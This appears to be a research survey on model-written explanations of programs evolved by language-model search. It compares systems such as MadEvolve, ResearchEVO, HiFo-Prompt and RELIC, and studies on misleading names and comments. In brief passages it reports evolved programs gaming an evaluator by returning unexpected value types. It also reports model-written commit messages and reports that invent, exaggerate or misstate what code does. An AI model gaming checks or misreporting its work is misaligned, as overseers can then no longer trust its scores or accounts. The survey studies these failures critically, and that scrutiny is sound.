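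This model can produce new evidence about the program, unlike the one that writes MadEvolve's comparisons. Zhao and colleagues tried the system on two problems, and the results show how much this ability helps and what it leaves unsolved.

The first problem was correcting errors in quantum computers. A decoder infers which errors occurred from the readings of many detectors. It represents the possible errors as weighted connections in a graph and searches for the combination with the lowest total weight that explains the readings. The evolved program adjusts the weights before this search. It multiplies a weight by 1.5 if the error is near the boundary of the device, by 1.0 if it is in the interior, by 1.2 if it touches the quantity being protected, and by 1.3 if it involves an isolated detector. This lowered the error rate on data from Google's quantum hardware by an average of 0.9% in relative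 terms.

The interior factor is 1.0, so multiplying by it changes nothing and the program effectively uses only three factors. The generated paper still defines all four indicators, and Zhao and colleagues describe the combination of all four as the algorithm's novelty.

A more serious problem is the generated paper's account of where the constants came from. According to its methodology section, they were chosen by varying each constant on a validation set and keeping the best combination. Zhao and colleagues report that the constants came from the evolutionary search, in which a language model proposed whole programs and the system favoured those with lower error rates. The finished code contains no record of either process. A model that writes a methodology section from the code has to guess how the constants were chosen unless it also receives the program's lineage, which MadEvolve at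 least extracts.

The generated paper also links the factors to known physics. For example, it attributes the boundary factor to the way qubits at the edge of the device lose their state. Zhao and colleagues find this impressive because, they argue, the search had no knowledge of quantum physics. That is doubtful, because GPT-4o, their default model for writing the candidate programs, had very likely encountered quantum error correction in its training data. If the idea came from the literature, finding an explanation for it there is unsurprising.

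The citation check also does not establish whether an explanation is right. The result of "zero fabricated citations" means only that every cited paper is in the collection, not that each paper supports the sentence citing it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may cite papers wrongly or over-generalise, and they want people to review the generated papers before submission.

Experiments were more informative on the second problem, training neural networks to solve physical equations. The evolved algorithm limits how quickly certain weights in the training objective can change, keeps those weights within a fixed range, and adds shortcut connections between layers. Removing any one of these increased the error, which is good evidence that each contributes.

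The generated paper also introduces three new diagnostic measures, observes that lower values of these measures accompany lower error, and presents a causal chain from limited updates through a smoother training landscape to better solutions. The ablations support the two ends of the chain, but only correlations support the steps in between.

### Explanations in an interface

Some systems explain programs in an interface, often while the search is still running. EvoMaestro is based on eight interviews that Liang and colleagues held about a finished run. Participants thought aloud as they explored the run in the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source search system, and then commented on early designs for a new interface.

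Two participants found the short descriptions attached to the edits the most helpful information, although the interface made them easy to miss. They also wanted an overall summary, like a report, of the directions the programs had explored. Other complaints were that comparing programs was tedious and that there was too much information without any focus.

EvoMaestro first shows an overview of all the programs and their strategies. A user who selects a program can read a model-written explanation of it, see notes on individual lines, or compare it with other programs. The user can also pause the search, suggest a direction in plain language, merge programs or ban an unproductive approach. These controls make wrong explanations more harmful, because a user who believes one might shut down a promising branch too early.

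Twelve participants used both EvoMaestro and the ShinkaEvolve interface. Liang and colleagues report that EvoMaestro helped them understand and steer the search and reduced their mental workload. An expert also used the system during a seven-day run on a real optimisation task. These results concern the interface as a whole, including its overviews and controls. They don't establish that the individual explanations are faithful, because a fluent but wrong explanation can still reduce the effort of reading code.

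Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied how 11 outside mathematicians used an interface for AlphaEvolve. Over three months, the mathematicians applied it to new research problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. They ran more than 2,300 experiments and have since published several papers on what they found.

The study was qualitative. Its main finding is that the mathematicians alternated between two activities, which Bäuerle and colleagues call sensemaking (interpreting results) and intentmaking (working out what the search should do). A surprising program could lead them to rewrite the problem instead of the program. Understanding a program here is part of deciding what to try next, so a report that arrives only at the end of the search may come too late to help with that decision.

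An AlphaEvolve run can generate tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, so Bäuerle and colleagues saw little value in showing users all of the code. Their dashboard shows the best scores, the family tree and a quick overview of any program the user selects. When a user sets up an experiment, a language-model assistant writes the starting program and the evaluator. The designers also encourage the assistant to write code that visualises the results, so that users can get an idea of how a program behaves without reading it.

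Such pictures have an advantage over prose because somebody has to run the program to draw them. A bar chart of the free space that c12 leaves in a bin each time it places an item would have no bars between 8 and 21. This would make the central feature of c12's strategy obvious, though it is easy to miss in the code. The chart wouldn't show why avoiding those gaps helps, and a mistake in the model's plotting code would make it misleading. But it would show how the program actually behaved, and a reader could compare any written summary with it.

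The interface also includes an agent that looks for known ways of cheating the evaluator. In-house experts had seen programs get undeservedly high scores by returning an unexpected type of value. The agent inspects the setup before the search begins, so there is no finished program for it to explain.

### Inputs, outputs and checks

The systems differ most in what the model has to work with and in what anyone did to check the result.

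| System | What the model receives | What it produces | Reported check or evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MadEvolve | Starting and final code, scores, scientific background | Report in eight parts | A human expert reviewed each report and the final code |
| EvoSpeak | Formulas, meanings of the variables, description of the problem | Prose analysis | Planned assessment of fidelity, but no results |
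| InferenceEvolve | One program, dataset name, source label | One methods paragraph | None for the paragraphs; two graduate students reviewed separate classifications |
| ResearchEVO | Final code, related papers, results of its own experiments | Complete research paper | Automatic check that cited papers are in the collection |
| EvoMaestro | Code of individual programs | Explanations and notes on individual lines | Comparison of understanding and workload with 12 users |
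| AlphaEvolve interface | The user's description of the problem | Experiment setup, including code for visualisations | Test runs of the setup; qualitative study with 11 mathematicians |

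## Descriptions written while the search is running

The systems in the previous section explain a program after the search has finished. In other systems, the language model writes text during the search, and later prompts include it. The text may be a plan for the next program, a lesson from earlier ones or an instruction about what to change. It can also serve as a summary, since the best program often has a description attached when the search ends. But the text's main purpose is to help the search find better programs, and it can do that without describing any program correctly.

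### A stated idea with every program

Evolution of Heuristics, which Liu, Tong and colleagues published in 2024, was one of the first systems to write descriptions during the search. Each candidate consists of a short description of an idea and the code that implements it, and the evaluator runs only the code. The model receives both the description and the code of the earlier candidates it edits or combines, and it writes both for the new one.

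*HiFo-Prompt* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adapts these prompts for its own system. In the bin-packing version, the model first describes its new algorithm in one sentence and then writes the scoring function. The sentence is therefore a plan, and the prompt has no step for correcting it once the code exists. Later prompts present the same sentence as the parent's "algorithm description". If it is wrong, the model writes the next edit with a false description of the parent, though it also has the code. A search of this kind produced the bin-packing program from Evolution of Heuristics whose "weighted average" doesn't average anything.

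HiFo-Prompt also uses the descriptions to measure how varied its population is. It calculates the proportion of all program pairs whose descriptions differ by at least one character. If the proportion falls below 0.3, the system requests more unusual ideas in its next prompts. Chen and colleagues argue that their fixed format removes trivial differences in wording, so any remaining difference reflects a deliberate change to the algorithm. That seems optimistic, because a model can easily describe the same code in two ways, and the system would then count two copies of one program as variety.

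### Lessons, notes and measured hints

HiFo-Prompt's main addition is a pool of up to 30 design principles. After each generation, a model receives the descriptions, the code or both for the top 30% of the population (two or three programs out of eight). It must extract one or two "concise, generic, and performance-positive" principles that would apply to other optimisation problems. One sample sentence in the prompt is "Prioritize choices that maintain flexibility for future decision-making steps."

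That sentence fits c12, the bin-packing program from the worked example, which avoids leaving small unusable gaps. It also fits WorstFit and many other heuristics, so nobody could use it to work out where c12 puts an item of 60. A principle written under the instruction to be generic leaves out the details needed to test it as a description of one program.

Each new prompt contains the three principles with the highest utility

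U = E − 0.1 · log(N + 1) + B

where E is a running measure of effectiveness, N is the number of times the system has used the principle, and B is a bonus of 0.2 for use within the last two generations. After the evaluator scores the new program, the system turns the score into a credit, which is high for a new best program and can be negative for a below-average one. It then updates all three principles by the same rule, E_new = 0.7 · E_old + 0.3 · credit. A principle can gain credit even if the model ignored it and followed the other two.

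The pool seems to help the search. Without it, the gap to a strong reference method on 50-city travelling-salesman tours rose from 6.63% to 13.76%. On sequences of 5,000 Weibull items, the kind c14 evolved on, the excess over the minimum number of bins rose from 0.69% to 1.27%. However, this ablation removes both the extracted principles and the ready-made ones the pool starts with. Chen and colleagues gave the same starting principles to four other systems and saw little change, so those principles alone probably don't explain the benefit.

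Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* keeps running notes that contain summaries of earlier code proposals, a scratchpad of insights, and recommendations for what to try next. Sakana AI presents the notes as an aid for people who want to improve the results further. The ablations in its announcement cover how the system picks parents, rejects near-duplicates, and chooses between language models, so they don't show how much the notes contribute.

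*LLaMEA-SAGE* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2026) derives its text from measurements, whereas the text in the preceding systems is a language model's interpretation. The system evolves complete optimisation algorithms. It parses each program into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the code nest inside each other, and computes features such as the tree's depth, the number of parameters and the cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code. A statistical model then learns to predict the program's score from these features. The system uses SHAP, a standard method, to split each prediction into contributions from the individual features, and picks the feature with the largest contribution. It then adds one line about that feature to the next prompt, such as an instruction to increase the cyclomatic complexity.

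This line has a firmer basis than a model's impression, but it only reports a correlation. Van Stein and colleagues don't claim that the correlations are causal, but they argue that even noisy ones can usefully guide the early part of a search. On one of their two benchmarks, the guided version reached an average score in 50 evaluations that the unguided version didn't reach in 200. However, with only five runs per method, the difference wasn't statistically significant on either benchmark (p = 0.44 on both).

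### Searching over ideas instead of code

*Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a top-down search, in which the population consists of written principles. The model combines or changes the principles and writes code for each one, and each principle receives the evaluator's score for its code. The paper calls the usual approach bottom-up, because the search produces code and then draws lessons from it.

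A third version keeps a population of principles and a population of programs, and moves between them in both directions. In distillation, the model receives the best principle, the best program and their scores. It must write a sharper principle of at most 80 words that "captures what makes the code effective", and then a new function that implements it. In the opposite step, grounding, the model writes new code that follows a principle but also explores structure "that the principle does not capture".

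Nguyen and colleagues gave the top-down and bottom-up versions the same number of model calls and evaluations. They first compared the simplest form of each search on five optimisation tasks, where the top-down version found better programs in most cases. They then compared the two versions on four routing problems at three sizes, using both a population-based search and a tree search. Without transfer from other problems, the top-down version won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. On 500-city tours, the population-based search came within 5.93% of the best method when it started from principles and within 11.33% when it started from code. DeepACO, which uses a trained neural network, was the best method in 10 of the 12 problem settings.

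The table shows results from other tasks for the population-based versions. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Task and measure | Code first | Principles first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tours of 100 to 199 cities, gap to the optimum | 2.23% | 2.24% | 2.29% |
| Standard tours of 500 to 999 cities, gap to the optimum | 1.43% | 0.96% | 1.24% |
| Four invented optimisation problems, average rank | 4.25 | 3.12 | 1.62 |
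| Four equation-discovery datasets, average rank | 5.00 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Four protein-design datasets, average rank | 4.00 | 2.50 | 2.56 |

In another experiment, the system evaluated only half of the candidates and kept the rest, unscored, for use in later prompts. Training progressed more slowly, but the principles-first version did better on the standard tours than it had with full evaluation, and its gap on the largest group fell to 0.87%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fewer evaluations reduce overfitting to the training instances.

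They also offer a theoretical reason why searching over principles could help. Let κ be the step that turns a program into a description, and g the step that turns a description back into a program. L is a program's average loss on new problem instances, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The cost of going through text is

δ = sup over all programs θ of [ L(g(κ(θ))) − L(θ) ]

which is the most that performance can worsen when a program is replaced by one written from its description. If L* is the lowest possible loss and the search has n training instances, the expected loss of the program it finds satisfies

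principles first: E[L] − L* ≤ δ + √(I_text / 2n)

code first: E[L] − L* ≤ √(I_code / 2n)

Here I_text and I_code measure how much the selected principle and program, respectively, depend on the particular training instances. A short principle can encode less about those instances, so the second term in its bound may be smaller. Searching over principles looks attractive when this reduction exceeds δ. The bounds are upper limits, so they can't establish that either method will perform better.

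The theory doesn't show that the descriptions are faithful. δ compares scores, and two programs can score alike while making different decisions. The derivation also assumes that κ(g(K)) = K for every principle K, meaning that describing code written from a principle always gives back that principle. In practice, the model may leave out part of the principle when it writes the code.

### Principles shared between agents

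*RELIC* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extends the idea to several agents that plan routes or schedules together. Each agent has its own program with its own inputs, so one agent can't simply run another's code. Instead, the agents share written principles. A principle might advise deferring a task when a less busy teammate could do it much faster, and each agent would implement this with whatever information it has.

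After each batch of tasks, a model takes the new program from each agent that raised the team's score most and writes a principle based on it, without code or variable names. The principle goes into a shared store. When another agent uses it to revise its program, the system records the use and any gain in the team's score. A principle's rating is its total gain divided by its number of uses, plus a bonus if it has been tried only a few times.

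Losses count as zero in this total, so a principle that produces one gain of 10 and nine losses of 5 has the same average as one that produces ten gains of 1. This makes sense for a search, which can reject the harmful revisions and keep the good one, but it makes the rating a poor guide to whether a principle is generally right.

RELIC had the best result in 16 of 24 settings on its main path-planning and scheduling tasks. On one path-planning task, the other methods trailed it by 25% to 37% at the smaller size. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the agents' roles and inputs, the older system ReEvo beat RELIC on the same task, by 2% at the smaller size and 16% at the larger. The competing methods searched separately for each role, without exchanging code or principles, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of sharing.

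Most individual revisions lowered the team's score. Revisions based on a principle from the shared store lowered it 65.8% of the time and improved it 9.5% of the time. Revisions based only on feedback about an agent's own role lowered it 73.0% of the time and improved it 9.0% of the time. Still, removing the shared-store revisions worsened the final result in all eight ablation settings, by 2% to 18%, so the occasional successes were evidently enough to make the text worthwhile.

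### Helpful text can still be false

A false description of a program can still be good advice, so such results do not show that the principles correctly describe the good programs they came from. Suppose a model reads c12 and reports that the program uses the emptiest open bin with plenty of room when no tight fit is available. In fact, c12 uses the earliest bin where the gap would be 22 or more. But the best heuristic that Herrmann and Pallez designed for Weibull items does fall back on the emptiest such bin. In a search on those items, the false description of c12 could lead directly to an excellent program, and a system like HiFo-Prompt would then raise the description's rating.

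Scoring in these systems can't detect such an error. When the two-population version distils a principle from a program, the principle's score comes from the new function that the model writes alongside it. The system never checks whether the principle was true of the original program.

A good score is weaker evidence about the text when the next model also receives code, as it often does. The distillation prompt includes the best program, so the model can copy a useful part of the code even if its principle gets that part wrong or doesn't mention it. When the tree-search version transfers principles from one routing problem to another, the prompt for writing the new code also contains the old code. The rebuilding test avoids this problem by withholding the original code.

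There is good evidence that the content of the text matters. When Nguyen and colleagues deliberately used a wrong or mismatched account of the source problem in their transfer experiments, passing on principles did worse than passing on code in 10 of 12 settings for the population-based search and 9 of 12 for the tree search. RELIC's teams also did worse when the shared store contained corrupted principles. Rating the principles by results reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

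These experiments make it more likely that a helpful principle contains something true about the problem, but the principle may still describe a particular program inaccurately. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in *RELIC* that textual principles offer "neither semantic fidelity nor formal confidentiality".

### Comparing stated ideas with their code

In *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, Nguyen and colleagues print five of their best principles next to the code that implements them. Four of the five pairs contain at least one clear mismatch.

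Three of these four programs score possible next stops for delivery vehicles. They are used in ant colony optimisation, where simulated vehicles choose each stop at random but are more likely to choose one with a higher score. The fourth program decides which links in a travelling-salesman tour to penalise.

| Program | Stated principle | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Routes with a time limit | Encourage underused connections | Contains no such term, and receives no record of which connections are in use |
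| Routes with limited vehicle capacity | Prefer customers in compatible directions | Uses only the distance between the two customers |
| Routes that don't return to the depot | Promote exploration of less dominant regions | Multiplies all options from a stop by the same number, which then cancels almost exactly |
| Travelling-salesman tours | Take account of angles between links | Computes an "angle" from a link's length and the average distance to nearby cities |

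Some of these are easy to find. The time-limit program multiplies three factors, for distance, capacity and duration, and has nothing for the last two of its five principles. In the capacity program, the direction term is labelled a "placeholder" in a comment. Others are harder to find. The capacity program is also supposed to make customers with large demands less attractive, but its demand factor depends on the customer that the vehicle is leaving, so it is the same for every possible next stop and doesn't affect the choice.

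In the most striking case, the description of the travelling-salesman program begins with clustering, and the code heavily penalises links between clusters. Two cities count as neighbours if they are within 1.5 units of each other. Researchers often place random test cities in a unit square, where no two points are more than about 1.42 apart, so all the cities form one cluster and the penalty never applies. If the coordinates run into the thousands, hardly any city has a neighbour within 1.5 units, so the clustering method gives nearly all of them the same "noise" label and there is again almost nothing to penalise. Although the clustering has little or no effect at either scale, the program came from the half-evaluated search, which had the lowest gaps of any method on the standard tours.

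The fifth pair matches fairly well. Its principle is to apply a logarithmic adjustment to nearby cities and a negative penalty to distant ones, and the code does both.

Five examples can't show how common such mismatches are. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a principle may be "imperfectly realized in code" and advise reading the principle and code together. They also argue that stating the idea first makes the search more interpretable, because readers can see why the model proposed a program. This is a fair point about the model's plan, since finished code often doesn't record what its author was trying to do, and a plan at least gives readers something specific to look for.

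Van Stein and colleagues measured a related mismatch. Their instructions referred to features that software can count, so they could check whether each new program had changed in the requested direction. The model mostly followed the instruction when the prompt asked it to refine an existing algorithm, but ignored it when the prompt asked for a completely new one. A log of the instructions would therefore be a poor record of how the programs changed.

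Coding agents face a similar problem when they describe their own changes. Programmers attach a short note, called a commit message, to each change they save, and language models can now write these notes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *CodeFuse-CommitEval* that such messages may invent, exaggerate or omit changes. To test whether models can detect these errors, they took accurate messages from existing projects and had a model falsify some of them in seven ways, such as naming the wrong file or leaving out an important change.

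Six open models caught 86% of the false messages on average, but they also rejected about 36% of the accurate ones. They were clearly better at noticing a wrong component, file path or operation than a false statement of the change's purpose. Zhang and colleagues created the errors on purpose, so these figures don't measure how often agents misdescribe their own work. Newer models may do better.

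## Why a summary can describe what the code was meant to do

In most software, names, comments and other hints about the code's purpose match what it does, because a programmer chose them to fit. A model that relies on these hints is usually right. Evolutionary search weakens the match, because any edit can change the operations and the evaluator's score doesn't depend on whether the hints are still accurate.

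### Suggestive names

Suppose the scoring function in c12, the bin-packing program from the worked example, had kept the name `best_fit_score` from the heuristic the search started with. The name wouldn't change which bin c12 picks for each item. But it would make it easier to write that c12 uses the tightest bin and to overlook that it never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units.

Old names often survive because other code depends on them. The evaluator calls the evolved function by name, and in one MadEvolve run Li and colleagues told the models to keep the headers of two functions. The program in that run predicted the pressure of hot gas from simulations of dark matter alone. According to the run's report, the evolved program used parameters reserved for moving particles to model the gas instead. The report calls this "parameter hijacking", so a mismatch between a parameter's name and its use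 doesn't always make the model's summary wrong.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, measured how often names mislead. They took 600 short functions with human-written descriptions and renamed the functions and variables without changing what the code does. In one version the new names were neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and in another they came from an unrelated function. A model then chose between the correct description and that of the unrelated function. The table shows how often it chose correctly; guessing would give 50%.

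| Model | Original names | Neutral placeholders | Names from another function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Replacing the true names with placeholders made almost no difference to three of the four models, so their errors in the last column come from following false names rather than from lacking the true ones. All four models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

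In another test, Shen and colleagues changed one name at a time and scored the models' summaries by their overlap with the human descriptions. The average score was 16.8 after a change to the function's name, 18.5 after a change to a parameter and 19.0 after a change to a local variable. The function's name had the largest effect even though it appeared only about once per function, while the others appeared two or three times. This is unfortunate for evolved programs, because the main function's name is often the one name the search can't change.

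Shen and colleagues warned the models that the names might be wrong and asked them to substitute placeholders before answering. This improved several summaries, but the models never did as well with misleading names as with the original ones.

Removing every name in advance can also make summaries worse. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, gave GPT-4o a program for the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game when the program had its original names, but when they were removed, it described grid updates line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper. Across a set of similar programs, its average summary score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and three other models lost between 11 and 20 points.

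However, a model judge gave those scores by comparing each summary with a reference description, so an accurate line-by-line account would also have lost points. If an evolved program's names are out of date, a line-by-line account could well be the more faithful summary.

Misleading names lowered accuracy less when Le and colleagues asked models for a program's output instead of its purpose. For example, they gave the name `compute_max` to a function that adds numbers. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 8.9 percentage points across four models and two sets of programs, compared with 20 to 40 points when models chose between descriptions. The two experiments used different programs and mostly different models, so this is only a rough comparison.

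Shen and colleagues found something similar when they asked for a variable's type, such as a number or a list, where the surrounding code determined it. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by about three points at most. Names seem to matter most when the question is what the code is for, which is what people usually want from a summary.

### Outdated comments and strings

Comments can be more misleading than names because they are often complete sentences that a model can copy. In this invented function, `gaps` lists the space that each bin would have left after taking the item:

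```python
def choose_bin(gaps):
    """Return the bin that leaves the smallest gap."""
    return gaps.index(max(gaps))
```

Suppose an ancestor used `min`, which made it BestFit, and an edit then replaced `min` with `max` and raised the score. The docstring stayed because it has no effect on the result. The function now returns the bin with the largest gap, but its docstring still describes the ancestor.

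A comment can also be wrong from the start if it states a plan that the code doesn't carry out. The bin-packing comment "to penalize large bins" may be an example.

There is less experimental evidence about comments than about names. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, built 1,800 faulty programming problems. A third contained false comments or hints, which GPT-4o wrote and people checked. The others lacked some necessary information. Fifteen models pointed out 12% to 57% of the faults without being asked, and 46% to 81% when the prompt told them to look for errors. GPT-4.1 improved from 23% to 81%.

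These figures combine false comments with missing information, and the models were asked to write code, not explain it. Still, the figures suggest that many models can find a contradiction but don't check for one unless prompted. A summary prompt could easily include that instruction.

### Resemblance to a textbook algorithm

Even code without any informative words can suggest the wrong purpose. In the next two lines, `a` is the cost of the current plan `x`, `b` is the cost of a proposed plan `y`, and `random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

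```python
if b < a or random() < exp((b - a) / t):
    a, x = b, y
```

This looks like simulated annealing, a standard search method that accepts every better plan and occasionally a worse one. It accepts worse plans less often as the temperature, a positive number `t`, falls. The standard formula takes the exponential of `(a - b) / t`, which is negative for a worse plan. Here the subtraction is reversed, so the exponential is greater than 1 for every worse plan and the program accepts them all.

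The program therefore moves at random, whatever the temperature. It could still score well if another line stored the best plan found so far, so the evaluator might never reveal the mistake.

Models are good at recognising familiar algorithms by their structure. Le and colleagues reached this conclusion about four models after removing the names from solutions to programming-contest problems. Three models' summary scores fell by 3 to 6 points, and the fourth's rose slightly. The variable names in these solutions were already short, typically only two characters.

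A model's ability to describe what code was meant to do helps when the code follows the usual pattern, but the summary can hide a small departure from that pattern. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, 2026) reports that models often describe the intended algorithm even after the code has been altered.

A summary can also be too general to reveal such a change. One contest solution turns a string into a palindrome by comparing each pair of opposite letters and using the alphabetically earlier one for both. The models wrote that it "converts a given string into a palindrome by modifying characters symmetrically", whether or not the code kept its original names. This summary would also be true if the program used the later letter.

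Le and colleagues also tested whether models sometimes repeat a program's memorized output instead of working it out. They gave known programs new inputs that changed the correct output. On the contest problems, Llama 4 Maverick gave the old output nine times with the original names and three times with misleading ones, which suggests that familiar names had triggered the memorized answer. An evolved program is unlikely to be in a model's training data, but the standard algorithm it started from often is.

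### Background supplied in the prompt

Background from the prompt can turn a correct description of an operation into an unsupported claim about its purpose. This line compresses any number into the range between −1 and 1:

```python
y = x / (1 + abs(x))
```

If the prompt includes background on how dense clumps of matter distort cosmological measurements, a model may write that the line suppresses the effect of dense clumps. If the prompt is about finance, the model may write that the same line limits the influence of extreme trades. Either description can be true only if `x` becomes large in actual runs and the large values come from the source described, which can't be determined from the line and the background alone.

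MadEvolve has good reason to supply scientific background, since a cosmologist learns little from being told that a line of code compresses numbers. But the background describes a field in general, and the field's literature also covers problems that a particular dataset doesn't have. The experiments with names and comments didn't vary this background, so the evidence about its effect comes from individual reports.

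### Tuned constants that leave a component inert

In many evolved programs, a separate procedure tunes some settings after a model has written the code. This tuning can leave a component with no effect, for example by setting a factor to 1 or a weight to 0. The component stays in the program, along with any name or comment that explains its purpose. The interior factor of 1.0 in *ResearchEVO*'s quantum decoder also had no effect, although the search itself chose that value.

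The following simplified function, with invented values, smooths a map by reducing its fine detail:

```python
def weight(k_across, k_along):
    s_across, s_along = 10.0, 10.1
    return exp(-((s_across * k_across)**2 + (s_along * k_along)**2) / 2)
```

The code has one setting for detail across the line of sight and another for detail along it. Values of 5 and 15 would make it treat the two directions very differently, but the actual values are 10.0 and 10.1, so it treats them almost alike. Someone who looks only at the structure would describe the smoothing as direction-dependent, and would have to check the numbers to see that it hardly depends on direction.

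### The expert review of MadEvolve's reports

One of MadEvolve's reports contains this mistake about a very similar component. The run evolved a method for reconstructing the distribution of matter in the early universe. According to the report, the final program smooths the map differently in different directions to remove redshift-space distortions.

These distortions arise because astronomers estimate a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us. A map based on redshifts therefore looks squashed or stretched along the line of sight. But the simulations in this run used the true positions of the particles, so they contained no such distortions.

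Li and colleagues found that the tuned smoothing scales were very similar in every direction. When they also removed the feature by hand, the program's performance on the test simulations didn't change significantly.

They think the idea came from the research literature and might help with real surveys. They also say the single simulation used for training may have been slightly uneven by chance. They think it would have helped to explain in the prompt that the simulations have no preferred direction. Their published search prompt gives the size of the simulated box and its grid, but doesn't mention this.

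The report may well be right about why a model added the feature, but it is wrong about what the feature does in these runs. The model that wrote the report probably received part of the evidence for this. MadEvolve writes the tuned values back into the program before the report stage, so the nearly equal scales should have been in the code that the model received.

Li and colleagues also argue that a technique must improve the score to appear in a report. Their own test shows that this claim is too strong, because the score measures the whole program and a useless component can survive alongside useful ones.

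The report on the radio-map run contains a similar claim. That program calculates an intermediate quantity called a potential:

Φ = −δ / (k⊥² + f · k∥² + k_s²)

Here δ is the strength of a density pattern, k⊥ and k∥ describe how finely it varies across and along the line of sight, and k_s is a constant. If f is 1, the formula treats all directions alike. According to the report, f is meant to reduce redshift-space distortions, which these simulations don't contain either.

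The tuned value of f is 1.055, which changes the potential by about 5% at most. The component may still be useful for another reason, since the foreground emission in this task affects some directions more than others, and Li and colleagues think a direction-dependent adjustment could help with that. They don't report a test without the component.

The reports also use invented technical names. Li and colleagues write that terms such as "spectral de-warping" and "coherence-gated fusion" aren't standard in cosmology and don't seem to appear on the internet. They suspect that "spectral potential" just means a potential expressed in terms of spatial frequencies.

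Once they had worked out what these names meant, they found most of the techniques reasonable. The "de-warping" step subtracts small-scale effects of gravitational clumping. The "fusion" step, which they consider new in this field, combines several versions of the density map and gives more weight at each scale to the versions that match the target better. Even when a summary is accurate, readers can't look up an invented name, and it's hard for them to tell a new technique from a familiar one.

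For the gas-pressure program, the experts checked the code and confirmed the report's main claim, that the program multiplies a density term by a temperature term. They didn't investigate whether the temperature model makes physical sense, and said that references to published equations would have made this easier.

That report also appears to be wrong in describing the density term as a power law. The formula that Li and colleagues take from the code adds a squared term, a power term and a constant, then replaces negative results with zero. It would be close to a power law only if one term dominated.

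The second reconstruction algorithm, which evolved from the best existing method, was the hardest program to understand. Its explanation combines so many cosmological concepts in such unusual ways that Li and colleagues found the algorithm difficult to interpret in detail.

But the same report's claim about the "gate" is precise, and the measurements support it. The program doesn't change patterns more than about 145 million light years across, which are those with a spatial frequency below k = 0.21 in the units cosmologists use.

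Li and colleagues believe the reports still sped up the experts' understanding, and they may well be right. An expert can use a report to find the right lines of code even when its explanation of them is wrong. These experts knew that the simulations contained no redshift-space distortions, but a reader who didn't know this could easily have accepted the explanation.

### How human comments compare

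Human-written comments can also describe what code used to do or was supposed to do. In *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared human comments with those by six language models on 4,985 Java methods from open-source projects. A trained classifier model flagged 15.05% of the human comments as inconsistent with the code, compared with 0.52% for GPT-4 Turbo and at most 3.95% for any of the six models.

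The classifier had learned from the editing histories of other Java methods. A method's old comment counted as inconsistent with the new code if developers had changed the comment and code together, and as consistent if they had changed only the code. On test examples labeled the same way, the classifier was right 87% of the time and found 81% of the inconsistent comments.

The result is good evidence that human comments go out of date more often, which makes sense because the models wrote theirs from the current code. But the percentages aren't reliable error rates. Judging by its published accuracy figures, the classifier wrongly flagged about 6% of the consistent comments in its own test set, a higher share than it flagged among any model's comments. A low rate could simply mean that the models' sentences don't resemble outdated comments.

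Another weakness of the training examples is that an outdated comment counted as consistent if a developer had changed the code and forgotten to update the comment. Nothing in the training was designed to teach the classifier to recognise a fluent explanation that gives a component the wrong purpose, as in the MadEvolve report.

Human ratings support the same ranking. Students with programming experience rated how consistent the comments on a sample of 357 methods were with the code, on a scale from 1 to 5. The human comments averaged 3.35, and the models' comments averaged between 3.44 and 4.02. All of this evidence comes from ordinary methods, most of which presumably have names that fit what they do. Evolved programs have fewer such names, so the models' advantage may not carry over to them.

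### When readers want the intended behaviour

Someone repairing a program may want to know what it was supposed to do, and Twist and Zhang (2025) used summaries for this purpose in *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*. They tested eight models on 164 short Python functions, each with one deliberately inserted bug. Each model summarised every faulty function, then wrote a new version from the summary and the function's name, without seeing the faulty code again.

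When the prompt only asked for a summary, 26% to 45% of the new functions passed all the tests, depending on the model. An accurate description of the bug would normally have produced another faulty function, so many of these summaries must have described the intended behaviour. When the prompt mentioned that the code contained a bug, the success rate rose to 52% to 65%. When asked to repair the code directly, the models fixed 42% to 61% of the faulty functions.

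Twist and Zhang also tried asking explicitly for the expected functionality, which gave an average success rate of 38.3%, against 37.9% for the plain request. The plain summaries were about as useful for recovering the intention as summaries written for that purpose. However, the functions come from a well-known benchmark, so the models may have recovered some of the correct behaviour from memory or from the function's name.

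The method worked much less well on the models' own incorrect programs, where neither summaries nor direct repair fixed more than 11% of the errors. A model that misunderstood a task when writing the code may misunderstand it again when explaining the code.

A summary that leaves out a bug can be exactly what someone repairing the code needs. The mistake is to present intended behaviour as actual behaviour. MadEvolve's report could have described both by explaining that the smoothing was apparently meant to correct redshift-space distortions, but that the simulations contained no such distortions and the tuned scales made the smoothing almost uniform.

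## Testing a summary by changing the code

A summary of what code was meant to do can read exactly like a summary of what it does. One way to tell them apart is to change what the code does and see whether the summary changes too. The idea comes from software testing, where programmers put small faults into a working program to see whether its tests catch them. Testers call these faults mutations, but this report uses the term "planted changes" to avoid confusion with the edits a search makes.

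Khatib and colleagues developed this into a test of summaries, with four steps:

1. A language model summarises the original program.
2. The tester plants a small change that alters the program's behaviour.
3. The model summarises the changed program in a fresh session, with the same prompt.
4. A rater compares the two summaries and decides whether they reveal the change.

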